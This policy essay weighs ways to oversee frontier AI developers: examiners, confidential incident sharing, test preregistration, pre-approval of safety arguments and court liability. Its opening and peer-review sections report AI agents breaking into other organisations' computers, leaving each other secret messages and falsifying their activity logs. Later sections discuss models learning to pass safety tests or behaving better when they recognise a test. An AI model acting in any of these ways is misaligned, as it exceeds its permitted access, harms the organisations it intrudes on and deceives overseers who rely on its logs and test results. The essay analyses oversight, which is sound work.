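AI developers have already given outsiders access, but have set the terms themselves. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI gave access to the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A bank examiner would not have had to accept those limits. Their report still revealed a lot, including that agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs.

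Regulatory capture is a serious danger in overseeing AI developers, perhaps worse than in banking. An examiner would have only a handful of potential industry employers, all of which pay far more than the government. She would also depend on the developer's staff to explain systems that few other people understand. Rotating examiners and having one team compare several companies should help, though there is little direct evidence that either does.

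Any regulator of such a small and technical industry would face pressure to defer to it, and one that relied on the companies' written reports would know less than one with its own examiners. But Silicon Valley Bank's examiners knew a great deal and still acted too slowly. Peter Wills, who in 2025 made a detailed case for supervising AI developers, would let supervisors block, delay, modify or reverse a model's release. American examiners of AI developers would need powers like these, and deadlines for using them when a company left a known danger unfixed.

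### Confidential peer review

INPO's members could be candid because they shared the consequences of an accident, rarely competed for customers and feared the NRC. AI developers would share the consequences of an accident only in part, they compete hard, and no American regulator can shut them down.

Different developers' AI systems seem to have similar faults. Mission Local reported that, after OpenAI described the Hugging Face hack, the public learned that Anthropic's and Meta's systems had also got into other organisations' computers. A warning from one developer might therefore have helped the others look for the same behaviour.

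Kolt and colleagues' proposal accounts for competition between developers. Developers would give details of how they train their models only to government. They would share information on risks, incidents and safeguards with government, independent experts and any other developers that contributed such information. An incident report could describe what a model did without revealing its design. Each developer might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as it took part in good faith.

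The rule that only contributors receive information gives smaller companies a good reason to join. The incentive is weaker for the leading developer, which may think it has the most to reveal and the least to learn. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the company's name from some reports to competitors, but they accept that readers may guess it from the contents. Guessing would often be easy because there are only a few frontier developers.

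The proposal also discusses protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports. This would encourage candour, but it could leave accident victims without compensation. A narrower protection might stop courts from using the report itself as evidence while still letting victims sue over what happened. Some of the proposal's contributors worked at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in limiting its liability, though the proposal also calls for legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

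The best objection to confidential sharing is that it could replace disclosure to the public or the government. AI companies could accept INPO's condition that the regulator still hears of every reportable event, but that condition would achieve little while so few events are reportable.

### Registering tests before the results

Trial registration worked best when researchers who didn't register could be refused something valuable, such as publication or a drug's approval. No American official can withhold anything comparable from a frontier AI developer, so an AI registry would depend on fines or on customers who insisted on checking it.

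A developer could meet disclosure requirements and still report a misleading test result. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. If the developer tests it once, the model will very probably fail, and the developer can truthfully report the failure. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A useful registry entry would therefore state the number of attempts, as well as the model version, the tools available to the model and the result that would count as dangerous.

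Registration would also show how many times a developer had tried to pass a safety test. If a model fails, the developer may retrain it and test it again. The retraining might remove the danger, or it might only teach the model to pass that test. Readers who see only the final result wouldn't know to ask which happened.

AI testers object that much of their work is exploratory, because they often discover a dangerous ability while looking for something else. A rigid plan could discourage them from following up such discoveries. Medical researchers have the same problem and handle it by separating a trial's main outcome from exploratory ones. A developer could likewise register only the few tests that decide whether it releases a model or gives it wide access inside the company, and label everything else exploratory.

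Publishing a full test in advance could ruin it, since the questions might end up in a model's training data. The developer could instead give the test plan to a regulator in confidence and publish it later. This would stop the developer from quietly changing the pass mark, but the model could still behave better because it recognised the test.

### A safety argument approved before operation

A nuclear operator cannot run a plant until the NRC has accepted its safety analysis. This requirement works only if the regulator can refuse approval, employs people who understand the design, and has time to examine the design before it changes. Regulators of AI developers mostly lack the authority, expertise and time to do this.

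If experts needed nine months to review a model and the developer replaced its models every three months, the first model would be three models out of date by the time they approved it. The developer would have to wait or use old technology, while foreign competitors continued without a review.

The NRC's rule on plant changes, which requires approval only for changes that cross certain thresholds, may partly suit frontier AI. A regulator could examine a developer's general safety argument once, then require approval when a new model crossed a threshold. The threshold might be the first model that can break into well-defended systems without help, or the first that the developer lets run unsupervised on the internet. Developers would need approval before heavy internal use as well as before release. They would decide for themselves whether a model had crossed a threshold, so inspectors would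 need to check those decisions.

The lack of an agreed risk measure is a problem, but it may not rule out licensing AI models. The United States licensed dozens of reactors before the first comprehensive estimate of meltdown risk in 1975. Engineers relied instead on physical limits and generous safety margins. But they understood how a pipe bursts far better than anyone understands why a model hacks a website. Early approvals of AI models would therefore offer much weaker assurance than a reactor licence does.

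*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, gives some support to strict approval. It examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health records, to see how AI developers might protect their models from theft. One option is a new federal regime under which developers of high-risk models would submit a security plan for approval, undergo inspections and face suspension if they broke the rules. Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security and likely compliance, but expect it to burden the industry most. Industry certification, voluntary cooperation and a scheme tied to government contracts all rate lower on security but burden developers less.

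These ratings are informed judgements, because the researchers found too little public data on companies' security to reach firm conclusions about which regimes worked best. Their evidence is stronger on what a regime needs: a capable regulator, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Regimes that neglected one of these had more gaps in security. A law that requires AI developers to describe their safeguards but provides almost no staff to check them neglects compliance in the same way.

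Mandatory regimes can also lapse. Congress let the authority for the chemical plant standards expire in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

### Letting courts judge the paperwork

Even where no regulator has to approve a safety argument, a court might judge it after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts can consider them when judging whether a company acted reasonably. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugboats did not have one. An AI developer could similarly be negligent for skipping an affordable precaution that its competitors also skipped.

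They suggest that courts could look to the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Among other things, the framework recommends a plan for halting development of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. A developer that followed the framework and kept records of its decisions would find it easier to defend itself. Kierans and colleagues conclude that documentation helps careful developers as well as the public, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records could reduce a nuclear operator's liability.

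That is plausible, but records can also show that a company knew about a danger and ignored it, so its lawyers may advise staff to write less down. A law requiring certain records would reduce this problem, because a missing record would be suspicious. The law would also have to require the risk assessments behind the records, since otherwise a developer could avoid having a damaging document by never doing the assessment.

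Liability also depends on the victim discovering the harm, being able to prove who caused it and having lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Services Australia learned who had entered its portal because OpenAI told it, and its losses seem to have been small, so the threat of a lawsuit gave OpenAI little reason to email the agency sooner.
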